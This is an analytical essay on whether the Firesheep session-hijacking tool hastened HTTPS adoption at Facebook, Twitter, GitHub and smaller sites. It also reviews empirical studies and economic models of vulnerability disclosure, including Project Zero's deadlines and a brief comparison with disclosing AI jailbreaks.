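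Delay was a more serious problem. Setting up an encrypted connection took two extra round trips between browser and server. A browser that had connected recently could skip one of them, but browsers tried this on only about half of the connections Google saw. Checking whether the site's certificate had been revoked could add hundreds of milliseconds to a first visit. Google was also working on a change to Chrome that would cut the two round trips to one.

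So when Firesheep appeared, the fix was known and complete, and the hardware for it was cheap. This helps explain why publicity led GitHub to adopt it within days. But it also weakens the case that Firesheep caused the later move to HTTPS, because companies tend to adopt a cheap fix eventually, especially once a big competitor has shown that it works.

### Other pressure on the large sites

Gmail is the best evidence that a giant free service could move to HTTPS without Firesheep. In June 2009, 37 academics sent Google's chief executive an open letter asking the company to consider encrypting Gmail by default. Google replied that free, always-on HTTPS was "pretty unusual in the email business" (Silicon Republic, *Gmail goes HTTPS by default*, 2010). It made the switch in January 2010, after news of repeated attempts to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists (Prince,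 *Google Gmail Switches HTTPS to Always On by Default*, 2010). In its announcement, Google mentioned snooping on public Wi-Fi and said it had been studying the question for months, so the attacks may have hurried a decision that was already close.

Before Firesheep, Gmail took 537 days to go from offering HTTPS as an option to making it the default. After it, Twitter took 335 days and Facebook took 917. This is little evidence that Firesheep sped up the move from optional to default HTTPS, though two sites are a small sample.

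On the other hand, Gmail's example had not been enough by itself, since Facebook and Twitter still offered no HTTPS setting nine months after Gmail switched. Dark Reading's *Facebook boosts security with SSL encryption* says Facebook faced criticism for not following Google sooner, especially after Firesheep came out.

Facebook's reply to Firesheep is probably the most important evidence about what would have happened without it. Adweek's *Facebook Admits it Can't Yet Protect Users from Firesheep* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company had been "making progress testing SSL access across Facebook" and hoped to offer it as an option "in the coming months". If that was true, work on the option had begun before Firesheep came out. A company facing criticism has an obvious motive to say a fix is coming, but Facebook did ship the option three months later, which would have been quick for a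 site of that size starting from nothing.

In January 2011, during the Tunisian uprising against President Ben Ali, Facebook's security team found that the country's internet providers were running code that recorded users' passwords as they logged in. According to the Atlantic's account, quoted in *Tunisia and Facebook* (Whitaker, 2011), Facebook responded by routing every request from Tunisia to HTTPS and asking people who had logged in during the attack to identify friends in photographs. It had both measures running across the country within five days. A provider could still have forced connections back to unencrypted HTTP, although Facebook said it had not seen this happen.

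This attack stole passwords as Tunisians logged in, so those who stayed logged in were safe, whereas Firesheep worked on people who were already logged in. HTTPS was part of the defence against both. Facebook moved the whole country to HTTPS in five days, which suggests that the testing it had mentioned in October was real.

Sixteen days after the Tunisian fix, Facebook offered the HTTPS setting to everyone. The announcement, which PogoWasRight reproduced, seems to reflect both Firesheep and Tunisia. It recommends the setting to people who use Facebook in "coffee shops, airports, libraries or schools", the kinds of places where Firesheep could be used. It also introduces a feature that asked users to name friends in photographs, much like the check used in Tunisia. Most likely, Facebook had begun the work before Firesheep's release in October, Firesheep made it more urgent, and the events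 in Tunisia gave it a final push.

Campaigners and politicians also pressed sites to adopt HTTPS, though Firesheep prompted some of that pressure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had started developing HTTPS Everywhere months before Firesheep's release. The human rights organisation Access launched its petition for HTTPS on the world's top 100 sites at about the same time as Firesheep, and Butler and Gallagher promoted it three weeks after the release. In February 2011 US Senator Charles Schumer held a news conference in a Manhattan coffee shop and released a letter to Amazon, Facebook, Twitter, Yahoo and eight other web companies. He blamed "easy-to-use hacking programs", according to The Yeshiva World's *Schumer Wants Websites To Adopt Secure Addresses To Stop Wi-Fi Hackers*. Newsday quotes Facebook as responding that it had announced an HTTPS option the month before.

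Schumer's letter can be credited partly to Firesheep, since he was complaining about tools like it and his news conference would have drawn much less interest without one. The break-in to Ashton Kutcher's account a few days later can also be credited to Firesheep, if the intruder did use it. Twitter introduced its HTTPS setting within weeks of both. No public statement shows that Twitter was already working on one in October 2010, so it is probably the best case for Firesheep's influence among the largest companies, although the only evidence is the timing.

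Edward Snowden's leaks about US mass surveillance came too late to have started this group's move to HTTPS. When newspapers began publishing the leaked documents in June 2013, Twitter had used HTTPS by default for more than a year, and Facebook had been moving its users over since the previous November. The leaks may have encouraged companies to finish the move. Gmail still let users turn HTTPS off after its 2010 switch, and removed that option only in March 2014 (Lidzborski, 2014, *Staying at forefront of email security*).

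### Small sites and free certificates

For the millions of smaller sites, price and difficulty were bigger obstacles than processor load. To use HTTPS properly, a site needs a certificate, which lets browsers check that they have reached the right server. Mozilla recalls that certificates used to cost up to hundreds of dollars a year and that adding HTTPS was difficult. Firesheep solved neither problem. Butler and Gallagher pointed out that the older tool Hamster could hijack any insecure site it came across, so small sites were exposed too. But Firesheep put very little pressure on their owners, because it came with code for 25 named targets and the press wrote about those.

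Let's Encrypt removed most of the expense and much of the work. ISRG announced the project in November 2014, issued the first certificate in September 2015 and opened the service to the public that December. Let's Encrypt had issued one million certificates by March 2016, 100 million by June 2017 and a billion in 2020. The 5% figure for April 2016 is therefore roughly what small sites had reached without it, including any effect Firesheep had on them. The share doubled in the next ten months. W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of Let’s Encrypt as SSL certificate authority* now finds Let's Encrypt certificates on 60.5% of all websites.

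Some of those sites would have found a certificate elsewhere. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) says that Let's Encrypt can't claim all the credit. The starting point is also a bit uncertain, because Aas writes that 39% of page loads were encrypted when the service began, while ISRG gives the figure as "below 30%". Felt and colleagues also credit publishing platforms such as Squarespace, which can switch huge numbers of sites to HTTPS at once without most of their owners having to think about encryption.

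Google and the browser makers also gave sites reasons to move. In August 2014 Google started to favour HTTPS pages in search results, but only as "a very lightweight signal". Browsers began to restrict some new features to HTTPS, including Service Workers, which let a site work in the background or offline. Felt and colleagues think much of the change among top sites in 2016 happened because sites wanted to use such features and public demand was growing. They worked on browsers, so their judgement is informed, but they did not test it against other explanations.

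In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began to warn users who were about to enter a password or card number on an unencrypted page. These warnings explain the later growth of HTTPS better than they explain its reaching half of Firefox's page loads, which happened only the week after Firefox's warnings appeared. Threatpost listed them among the causes of that milestone, but they could have contributed only if sites had prepared in advance. Google had announced its plans the previous September. It later scheduled a much stronger step for October 2026, when Chrome would begin warning users by default before their first visit to any public site without HTTPS.

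Snowden's influence is easier to believe among small sites than at Facebook or Twitter, though harder to measure. In *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, a master's thesis on Let's Encrypt's first year, Aertsen (2016) presents mass surveillance as the problem that wider encryption would address, and attributes the slow progress to technical complexity and poor economic incentives. So even a scandal as large as Snowden's left most small sites unencrypted until someone made the switch easier, and it would be surprising if Firesheep had done more.

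### The web without Firesheep

Some security researchers give Firesheep wider credit. *HTTP Cookie Hijacking in the Wild* (Black Hat, 2016) says in its abstract that demand for online privacy "spearheaded" the spread of HTTPS, and that publicity about session hijacking, with Firesheep as the example, helped fuel that demand. But the claim is background for a talk on a different subject, and the researchers did not test it.

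Felt and colleagues give a different history in their introduction, but neither account is strong evidence about causes. They say large sites moved to HTTPS after tampering and surveillance came to public attention. The cases they cite are a phone company tracking its customers, cable companies injecting adverts and a Chinese attack system called the Great Cannon, all reported in 2014 or 2015. Yet their examples of sites that moved "in response" include Gmail and Twitter, which moved before those reports, in 2010 and 2012.

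The Black Hat talk's findings suggest Firesheep had less influence than the talk's abstract does. Of the 25 popular websites the researchers studied, 15 supported HTTPS but not everywhere, according to Threatpost's *Lack of Encryption Leads to Large Scale Cookie Exposure*. Nearly six years after Firesheep, many well-known sites were still making a version of the mistake it had exposed.

Firesheep caused GitHub to encrypt everything that week. GitHub would presumably have done so at some point anyway, but there is no reason to think it would have done so then. Firesheep probably also caused the fixes at Dropbox, Slicehost and Pivotal Tracker, but Hotmail's change was so large that work on it almost certainly began before Firesheep's release.

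Firesheep probably affected when Facebook adopted HTTPS more than whether it did. Given the earlier testing and the events in Tunisia, Facebook would likely have added an optional HTTPS setting during 2011 anyway. A reasonable guess is that Firesheep brought the setting forward by a few months, or perhaps as much as a year if the tests had been moving slowly. But having the setting six months earlier would have protected only the minority of users who switched it on. Firesheep may also have led Facebook to turn on HTTPS by default sooner, which protected everybody, but by 2012 the remaining obstacles were mostly technical, and a scare from 2010 would have done little to resolve them.

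Any gain at Facebook or Twitter mattered for the web as a whole, because a few popular sites carry so much of the traffic. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) say most page visits are encrypted because of a minority of popular sites, and the HTTPS share in the European provider's data jumped when just two sites switched. On the reading most favourable to Firesheep, its effect on two or three companies could have been visible in the overall figures for a while.

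Firesheep probably had almost no direct effect on small sites. It may have had an indirect effect by strengthening the commitment to HTTPS of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla, two of the five initial sponsors of Let's Encrypt, but both had been promoting HTTPS before Butler and Gallagher released it.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the 25 sites Firesheep targeted with similar sites. Without one, the evidence is enough to say that Firesheep caused quick fixes at a few small companies and probably hastened optional HTTPS at Facebook and Twitter, but not that it forced the web to adopt HTTPS.

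## Statistical studies: disclosure, patching speed and attacks

Firesheep is a single case. To learn whether publicity generally speeds up fixes, researchers have compared hundreds or thousands of flaws, mostly in software that people install on their own machines.

Someone who wants a flaw fixed can publish it, threaten to publish it on a set date, or release a working tool that exploits it. People often cite evidence about one of these as if it applied to the others. The evidence is strongest for publishing, which seems to get patches out sooner. The evidence for deadlines is encouraging but lacks a comparison group. Almost no research isolates the effect of releasing a tool like Firesheep.

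### Does publication get a patch out sooner?

The main study of vendors is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang. They used flaws recorded by CERT/CC and by SecurityFocus, the company behind the Bugtraq mailing list, to compare how likely vendors were to release a patch (an update that fixes the flaw) before and after the flaw became public. Publication multiplied the hazard rate, which is the rate at which vendors patched flaws that were still unpatched, by nearly two and a half.

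A hazard rate is the chance that something happens in the next short period, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose vendors have 100 unpatched flaws and patch 10 of them within a week. The weekly hazard is 10%. If the hazard stays at 10%, they patch 9 of the remaining 90 the week after, and they have patched more than half by the end of the seventh week. At two and a half times that rate, or 25% a week, they have patched more than half by the end of the third. But after a year they will have patched more than 99 of the 100 at either rate. So a much higher hazard can bring patches weeks earlier without greatly increasing the number of flaws that are eventually patched.

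The study also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster, and that open-source projects patched faster than closed-source vendors. Vendors have a financial reason to respond to publicity. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang cite evidence that software companies lose market value when someone discloses a flaw in their products.

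The biggest problem with the 2010 result is its baseline. CERT/CC then normally gave vendors 45 days before it published, so a vendor with an undisclosed flaw in CERT/CC's files already knew that publication was coming. For those flaws, the study compares publication with the threat of publication. It is weaker evidence of how vendors respond to a private report with no publication date, when they have the least reason to hurry.

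The choice of which flaws to publish, and when, isn't random. Someone who finds a flaw may go public because the vendor has ignored them for months, which would make publication look less effective than it is. Or CERT/CC may wait to publish until a patch is nearly ready, and publication would then look more effective than it is.

Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, used the data the team had made available, covering 2001 to 2003, to plot how long flaws stayed unpatched. The plot did not show vendors patching publicly disclosed flaws any sooner, and the post questioned the popular belief that public pressure speeds up patching. This doesn't refute the study. The regression is the better comparison because it is meant to separate severe flaws from trivial ones and careful vendors from careless ones, while a simple plot mixes them. Still, an effect that appears only after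 statistical adjustment is only as reliable as the adjustment, and "two and a half times" is less precise than it sounds.

Several vendors can share a flaw, often because their products contain the same code. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) used differences in how many vendors shared a flaw to estimate how competition affects patching time. They found effects from both direct rivals and vendors in other markets that had the same flaw.

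The effect of rivals makes sense if customers compare products. Customers can't easily switch to a vendor in a different market, so a likely explanation for the effect of vendors in other markets is the threat of disclosure. Once one vendor releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and use it against other vendors' users, so each vendor has to worry that another will finish first. But a flaw shared by many vendors may also be more serious or more widely discussed, which could speed up patches even without competition.

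The sites on Firesheep's list also shared a flaw, but they did not face this kind of pressure. Attackers already knew how session hijacking worked, so they learned nothing new about Facebook from GitHub's fix.

### Deadlines and Project Zero

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, much of it made by other companies. For over a decade before the team existed, Google's researchers let vendors decide when a flaw would become public. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed. The team then started giving vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, after which it would publish the flaw even if they had no fix.

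By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had set this deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them without a patch. It describes the other 95.5% as fixed under deadline, but that count includes patches that needed a 14-day extension. The team introduced the extension in February 2015 for vendors whose patch was almost ready. Since then, vendors have patched 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (84.5%) within the original 90 days and another 238 during the extension. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch.

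Vendors missed the 90-day deadline for 238 flaws, but patched four in five of them within the next two weeks. That is roughly what one would expect if vendors were scheduling their work around the deadline.

The main weakness is that Project Zero set the deadline for nearly everything it reported, so there are no similar flaws without a deadline for comparison. Google's experience from before the policy is the nearest substitute, but other things changed as well. Vendors got better at shipping updates, and Project Zero sends detailed reports, sometimes with a suggested patch. Project Zero's most specific claims are that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and that another released security updates twice as regularly. It doesn't name either vendor, and it presumably chose favorable examples.

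The team also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports that came without a deadline. If so, some of the gain comes from delaying fixes for bugs that other people reported, so a deadline can speed up one fix without making the vendor faster overall.

More recent data is available for individual flaws. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would reveal that a flaw existed about a week after reporting it to the vendor. The trial's log, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, gives the vendor, product and dates, but no technical details. By 3 November 2026, the log for that year listed 57 fixed flaws, with a median fix time of 42 days. Another six had passed the deadline unfixed, including five in Google's own Android and Pixel products. The two oldest of the six had gone unfixed for 231 days.

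So the threat of publication by a Google team was not enough to get Google's own phone flaws fixed on time. The median of 42 days is likely to rise, because 44 other reports were still open and within their 90 days, and the slow ones among them had not yet been counted.

The log fits the 2010 finding on open source. FreeType, a free library for displaying fonts, fixed four flaws in four days or less, and the Linux kernel developers took 7 to 31 days. Samsung's mobile division took 36 to 77 days. But a quick fix to shared code doesn't protect users until manufacturers build it into their products and, as Willis pointed out, users install the update.

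Silvanovich (2026) announced a stricter policy in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November 2026. Project Zero now publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, without a 14-day extension or an extra 30 days for users to install a patch. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich's main reason is that AI models help attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out how to exploit them from the patch almost immediately. AI has also increased the number of flaws the team finds, from a few a year in some products to several a week, which leaves little time to negotiate over each one.

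Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the deadline all at once would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. They also worried that they would rush to fix the bugs the team reported while more serious ones waited, and that vendors who thought they couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. In response, the team chose to cut the deadline gradually.

Vendors need to fix bugs much faster. Of the 63 reports in the 2026 log that were either fixed or overdue, 44 took more than 30 days and 27 more than 60. The new policy should at least provide better evidence than the old one. If fix times drop sharply around the two dates, the deadline is the obvious cause, but if they fall steadily, vendors may just be using AI to write patches faster.

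### Attacks after disclosure

Earlier patches are worth less if publication also brings more attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang tested this with honeypots, computers connected to the internet purely to record attacks. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so traffic that matches a known attack is almost certainly an attack. They used records from 14 honeypots over nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003, and picked 328 flaws at random from a public database.

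The study compared the change in attacks on a flaw after publication with the change over the same period for flaws that were still secret. Publication added about 0.74 attacks per computer per day, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true figure could be anywhere from close to zero to about 1.4. A patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 a day. With a different method, which gave each flaw its own baseline, the estimated effect of publication was only 0.11 a day, and attacks rose after a patch instead of falling.

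The study is decent evidence that publication attracts attackers, but poor evidence of how many it attracts. Attackers went after only 44 of the 328 flaws during the whole period, so a few popular targets could greatly affect the averages. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and they record attempts, not losses.

Arora and colleagues found that when a vendor published a flaw and its patch together, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days for flaws that became public without a patch. They concluded that attackers learn about flaws from patches and expect many people to be slow to install them. This matters less for a website like GitHub, where users don't have to install anything.

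A much larger study, Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), compared flaws made public through full disclosure with flaws reported first to vendors or security companies. It counted attacks in 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which flag suspicious traffic, at 960 firms. A Temple University course summary dates the alerts to 2006 and 2007.

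After full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached a larger share of the firms. They also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same under both approaches. The two researchers suggest on the LSE's business blog that full disclosure also got defences in place faster, so attackers gave up and moved on to other flaws.

That explanation is plausible, but the study infers it from when the attacks stopped. Attackers might also lose interest in an old flaw when a new one gets attention. The similar total is less reassuring than it sounds, because the attacks reached more firms and gave each of them less time to prepare. A large company with a security team might prefer a short burst of attacks to a long trickle, but a small one probably wouldn't. Mitra and Ransbotham make a similar point about weaker and less sophisticated groups, and don't conclude that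 either kind of disclosure is better.

As with patching, the flaws in the two groups may differ. People who publish without warning may choose flaws that are easier to exploit, or flaws in products from unresponsive vendors. Intrusion alerts also record attempted attacks, whether or not they succeed.

### How quickly attacks begin now

The honeypot data comes from a time when an average wait of weeks was normal. Current figures are very different, and they also differ from one another. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the security company Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026. *What 500,000 servers saw* (CrowdSec, 2026) uses attack reports from real servers running CrowdSec's free software. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) analyses CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to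 have used.

| Source | What it covers | Attacked within a week of publication | Slower attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pogorelec | Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026 | 71% | Remaining 29% |
| CrowdSec | 332 exploited flaws, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 63%, including 36% within a day | 22% took 8 to 30 days |
| Heaton | 1,656 flaws in CISA's catalogue | 23%, including some before publication | 47% took more than a year |

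Heaton's median of 272 days is much longer than the other two, and much of the gap comes from what each source measures. CISA started its catalogue in November 2021 and added many older flaws, and it can list a flaw long after the first attack. CrowdSec looks for the first attack itself. Its data also covers less than two years, so it is bound to miss some flaws that attackers first exploit many years later. For a new flaw that attackers want, the shorter times are a better guide. Heaton's figures are a reminder that old flaws remain dangerous for years if people don't install the patch.

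All three sources include only flaws that someone eventually attacked, so Rapid7's figure does not mean that 71% of published flaws come under attack within a week. In the honeypot study, attackers did not attack 284 of the 328 flaws during the observation periods.

Defenders are much slower. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers are known to be using. AI may be widening the gap. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes a measurable change in how fast people discover and exploit flaws. Silvanovich now treats the time between a patch and the first attack as effectively zero.

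This weakens one argument against publishing, since attackers may find the flaw anyway. It also makes publishing before a fix more dangerous, because attackers need less time to use what they learn. Mitra and Ransbotham found that the total number of attacks stayed the same, but they studied a period when defenders had longer to react. Their finding may not hold when attacks start within a day.

### What happens when the tool itself is public

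None of these counts separates flaws that had a public attack tool from flaws that didn't. The honeypot study's regression does include a variable for whether exploit code (code that attacks a flaw) was publicly available. The variable's estimated effect was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The regression is too weak a test to show that public tools make no difference. Its exploit variable also counts written explanations of how to exploit a flaw, so it treats a paragraph on a mailing list the same as a finished program. It doesn't record when the code came out, so it can't show whether attacks rose afterwards. The regression also has a separate term for nearly every flaw that attackers used, which leaves the exploit variable very little to explain.

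Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* covers research that looked more directly at the timing of exploit code. Attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them in about nine of the 15 months studied, and defenders were ahead in the rest. The researchers concluded that the timing of a code release can give either side the advantage. The monthly totals don't establish this, though it may well be right, because researchers tend to write exploit code for important flaws, which attackers would want to use anyway.

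Project Zero argues that the code it publishes does little to help attackers. It says the code typically covers only one of several steps in a real attack, so in almost all cases an attacker would need to do substantial further work to use it. Attackers skilled enough to do that work could usually find another flaw. This is a reasonable defence of Project Zero's policy, but it doesn't apply to Firesheep, which needed no further work on a suitable laptop. Project Zero also acknowledges that attackers may quickly reuse a complete exploit.

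The best-known recent dispute over a tool release concerned Microsoft Exchange, a program that organisations use to run their own email servers. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released emergency patches for several Exchange flaws that a hacking group was already exploiting. Eight days later the security researcher Nguyen Jang posted code on GitHub for ProxyLogon, the attack that combined these flaws. GitHub, which Microsoft has owned since 2018, removed the code within hours.

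GitHub said its rules allowed it to take down exploit code for a recently disclosed flaw that people were actively exploiting. Critics accused Microsoft of favouring its own product, since GitHub hosted plenty of attack code for other companies' software and a patch for Exchange was already out. Defenders of the removal replied that tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched. Both sides had a point, since a competent attacker could fix the code's few bugs, but those at risk were mostly organisations that had been slow to update. In June 2021 GitHub changed its rules to permit exploit code explicitly, but kept the right to restrict it during widespread attacks.

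The episode is nearly useless as evidence about tools. The security company ESET had counted at least ten groups attacking Exchange servers by the day the code appeared, so any later rise in attacks could have come from a campaign that was already growing. Copies of the code remained available elsewhere, so its removal can't be used to tell what would have happened without it. The code couldn't have pushed Microsoft into issuing a patch, because Microsoft had already done so. At most, it could have frightened server owners into installing one. The Firesheep precedent is about vendors that have refused to act, and none of these studies tests it.

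## Models of when publishing an attack helps defenders

There is no direct test of the Firesheep precedent, so anyone who applies it to a new flaw has to argue by analogy. Theory can help identify which similarities matter. A law professor, a team of economists and two AI governance researchers have each worked out when publishing security knowledge does more good than harm, and they list much the same things to check.

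### Swire: who learns more?

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Peter Swire, a law professor, wanted to know when computer security experts are right that there is no security through obscurity, and when soldiers are right that loose lips sink ships. In his model, a disclosure helps attackers if it reveals a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and it helps defenders if it teaches them a fix or alerts more of them to the problem.

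| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Open source: publish | Public domain: publishing changes little |
| Helps attackers a lot | Information sharing: tell chosen defenders | Military: keep it secret |

Computers and armies tend to fall in different cells because their attackers get different numbers of tries. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire gave the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who gets past it will walk round it next time and tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers get one try, learn little from it and can't share what they learn. Hackers can probe a firewall thousands of times with almost no effort and post what they find. In *Security & Obscurity* (2004), a post to a security mailing list,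 Swire wrote that these conditions "tilt heavily toward openness".

In Swire's model, the case for openness assumes that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design of defences and spreads good defences to other people. Where one of those assumptions fails, secrecy may be better, even for computers.

The 2001 draft describes two such cases. In the first, the defenders have patched every hole they can and a flaw remains, so attackers learn from openness but the defence doesn't improve. Swire's example is the periods in history when the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers wrote. In the second, the attackers are "script kiddies", who follow someone else's instructions step by step. If step 23 fails, a script kiddie may have no idea why and can't continue. Swire thought this gap in skill was a reason to hold back news of an attack until a patch exists,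 or to describe the flaw in terms that professionals understand but script kiddies can't use.

Firesheep revealed almost nothing new, so as information it belongs in the public domain cell, and publishing it should have changed little. But it was also a program that let people carry out the attack without following a long list of steps, and a model based only on who knows what leaves out much of the effect of making the attack that easy.

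In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the security specialist Adam Shostack praised Swire's article but pointed out that it ranks effects only as "high" or "low". He also thought that estimating how much attackers learn from each attack was harder than Swire allowed, and warned that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that it was often hard. Swire's matrix sorts the easy cases well, but it won't settle a case like Firesheep, where a release both enables attackers and pushes vendors to act.

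### Arora, Telang and Xu: how long should a vendor get?

Arora, Telang and Xu published a model in 2008 that treats disclosure as a question of timing. In the model, a coordinator such as CERT/CC decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor, knowing the disclosure date, decides when to ship a patch. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues call it the canonical model of the subject in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026).

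In outline, the vendor picks the patch date *t* that minimises

C(t) + λ × L(t, D)

where D is the date of publication. C is the cost of developing the patch, which is higher if the vendor hurries. L is what users lose to attacks, which grows faster once the flaw is public. The fraction λ (lambda) is the share of users' losses that the vendor ends up bearing, through lost customers, say, or a damaged reputation. Society would prefer the vendor to minimise C + L, with users' losses counted in full. Because λ is usually below 1, the vendor takes longer than it should.

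An earlier publication date pushes the vendor to fix the flaw faster, because the vendor loses more by delaying. But if the date is too early, attackers learn of the flaw before any vendor could have fixed it. The best date therefore lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy. Landolt and colleagues say 90 days became the industry norm.

Threatening to publish an attack is useful only when the vendor bears some, but not all, of its users' losses. If it bore all of them, it would already be working at the right speed and nobody would need to threaten it. The threat would also do nothing if the vendor bore none, because it would not care how many users attackers hurt. For jailbreaks, whose victims are often not customers, the share of losses the vendor bears (λ) could be close to zero.

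According to Landolt and colleagues, a grace period works only if attackers do not yet know the flaw, the vendor can patch it before attackers find it independently, and users have time to install the patch before attackers use it to work out the flaw. They argue that AI agents now make all three conditions less likely to hold, for much the same reasons that Project Zero gave for shortening its deadlines.

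The websites Firesheep targeted never met the condition that attackers not already know about the flaw. A grace period in 2010 could only have delayed novices' access to an easy tool, though that delay would still have had some value if novices posed most of the danger.

Later models add attackers who respond to incentives. In Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a hacker weighs the cost of searching for an unknown flaw, and disclosure can be the best policy only when that cost is small. A hacker who could easily have found a flaw gains little from reading about it. Enough users must also install the patch, as Landolt and colleagues note in their summary of the model.

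Their own model is about AI companies deciding when to release a powerful model, but part of it applies to attack tools. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw, build an exploit and use it. Giving both sides a new capability on the same day doesn't help the defender and can leave it worse off, but giving the defender a head start does help. They took the capability figures from a panel of language models, so the direction of this result is more credible than its size. By the same logic, someone who builds an attack tool helps defenders more by giving it to the vendor first.

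### Shevlane and Dafoe: does the analogy fit AI?

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also borrowed from that field. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that a malicious actor could do so too, and one of them argued against waiting months because software flaws are usually disclosed after only a short delay. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether either side was justified in comparing AI research to computer security.

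Shevlane and Dafoe start with attackers, who gain less from publication if they would have got the knowledge anyway, and gain nothing if they can't understand or apply it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a published attack but not to discover it themselves. Insights alone help people who are nearly experts, while ready-made exploit code also helps people with hardly any skill, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the script-kiddie case.

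To judge how much publication helps defenders, they ask whether it tells anyone something new, how many more people will then work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it. These factors favor publishing software flaws, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and a website can apply it immediately.

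Publishing an attack helps defenders less in fields where weaknesses are harder to fix than in software. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and the only complete remedy was for each building to give up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse is often more like this. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in familiar voices, which is useful and hard to change. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

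That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to jailbreaks, because Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research that gives people a new capability, not about flaws in a company's product. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the model's safeguards for everyone at once, much as Facebook could change its website, so the problem of getting a fix to millions of people mostly goes away. The problem remains for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and keep. In both cases, it also matters whether the weakness is what Shevlane and Dafoe call "baked into the fundamentals of the system".

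They also reject the popular excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing or that similar work is already out. They say a researcher should instead ask what the whole field ought to decide. Butler appealed to existing work when he pointed to the earlier hijacking tools, and their rule seems too strict in his case. It makes sense to ignore what others might publish next year, but Hamster had already been public for three years, which reduced the harm Firesheep could add.

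### Conditions for the precedent to transfer

All three models depend on some of the same facts. The table lists the conditions a new case must meet for Firesheep to be a good guide to it.

| Question | A tool release does best when | Firesheep in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Do attackers already know the flaw? | They do | Experts had known for years |
| How far does the tool lower the skill needed? | Not far | Very far |
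| Does a complete fix exist? | It does, and the vendor can afford it | Site-wide HTTPS with properly marked cookies |
| How fast does the fix reach users? | The vendor can apply it for everyone at once | At once if HTTPS was the default, slowly if it was a setting |
| Does the vendor bear the harm? | It bears enough to care, but too little to have acted already | Partly, through users who could complain or leave |

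A tool that only experts can use brings in few new attackers, but it also gives the vendor little reason to worry. Firesheep was frightening because it was easy to use. That ease put users at risk, but it probably also pushed vendors to act. Whether the tradeoff was worthwhile depends on the size of each effect.

### A worked example

Expected harm is roughly the number of attacks per week, times the weeks until the vendor fixes the flaw, times the harm per attack. The figures below are invented.

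| Invented figures | Private report | Tool release |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per week | 20 | 200 |
| Weeks until fixed | 50 | 4 |
| Harm per attack | $100 | $100 |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $80,000 |

The release reduces total harm because it makes the fix arrive 12.5 times sooner while multiplying weekly attacks by only ten. If the harm per attack is the same either way, the release breaks even when the fix arrives ten times sooner. With 200 attacks a week, the vendor would have to finish the fix within five weeks for the release to do no extra harm.

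The same calculation can be applied to Firesheep, using some real dates and a guess at when sites would have switched to HTTPS without it. GitHub encrypted its whole site in about 10 days. If it would otherwise have taken a year, Firesheep could have multiplied attacks on GitHub's users by about 36 before doing net harm. Facebook made HTTPS the default after 1,011 days. If Firesheep brought that forward by six months, the break-even multiple is only about 1.2, so an increase in hijackings of more than a fifth would have outweighed the gain for users who never turned on HTTPS themselves. Facebook also had far more users than GitHub.

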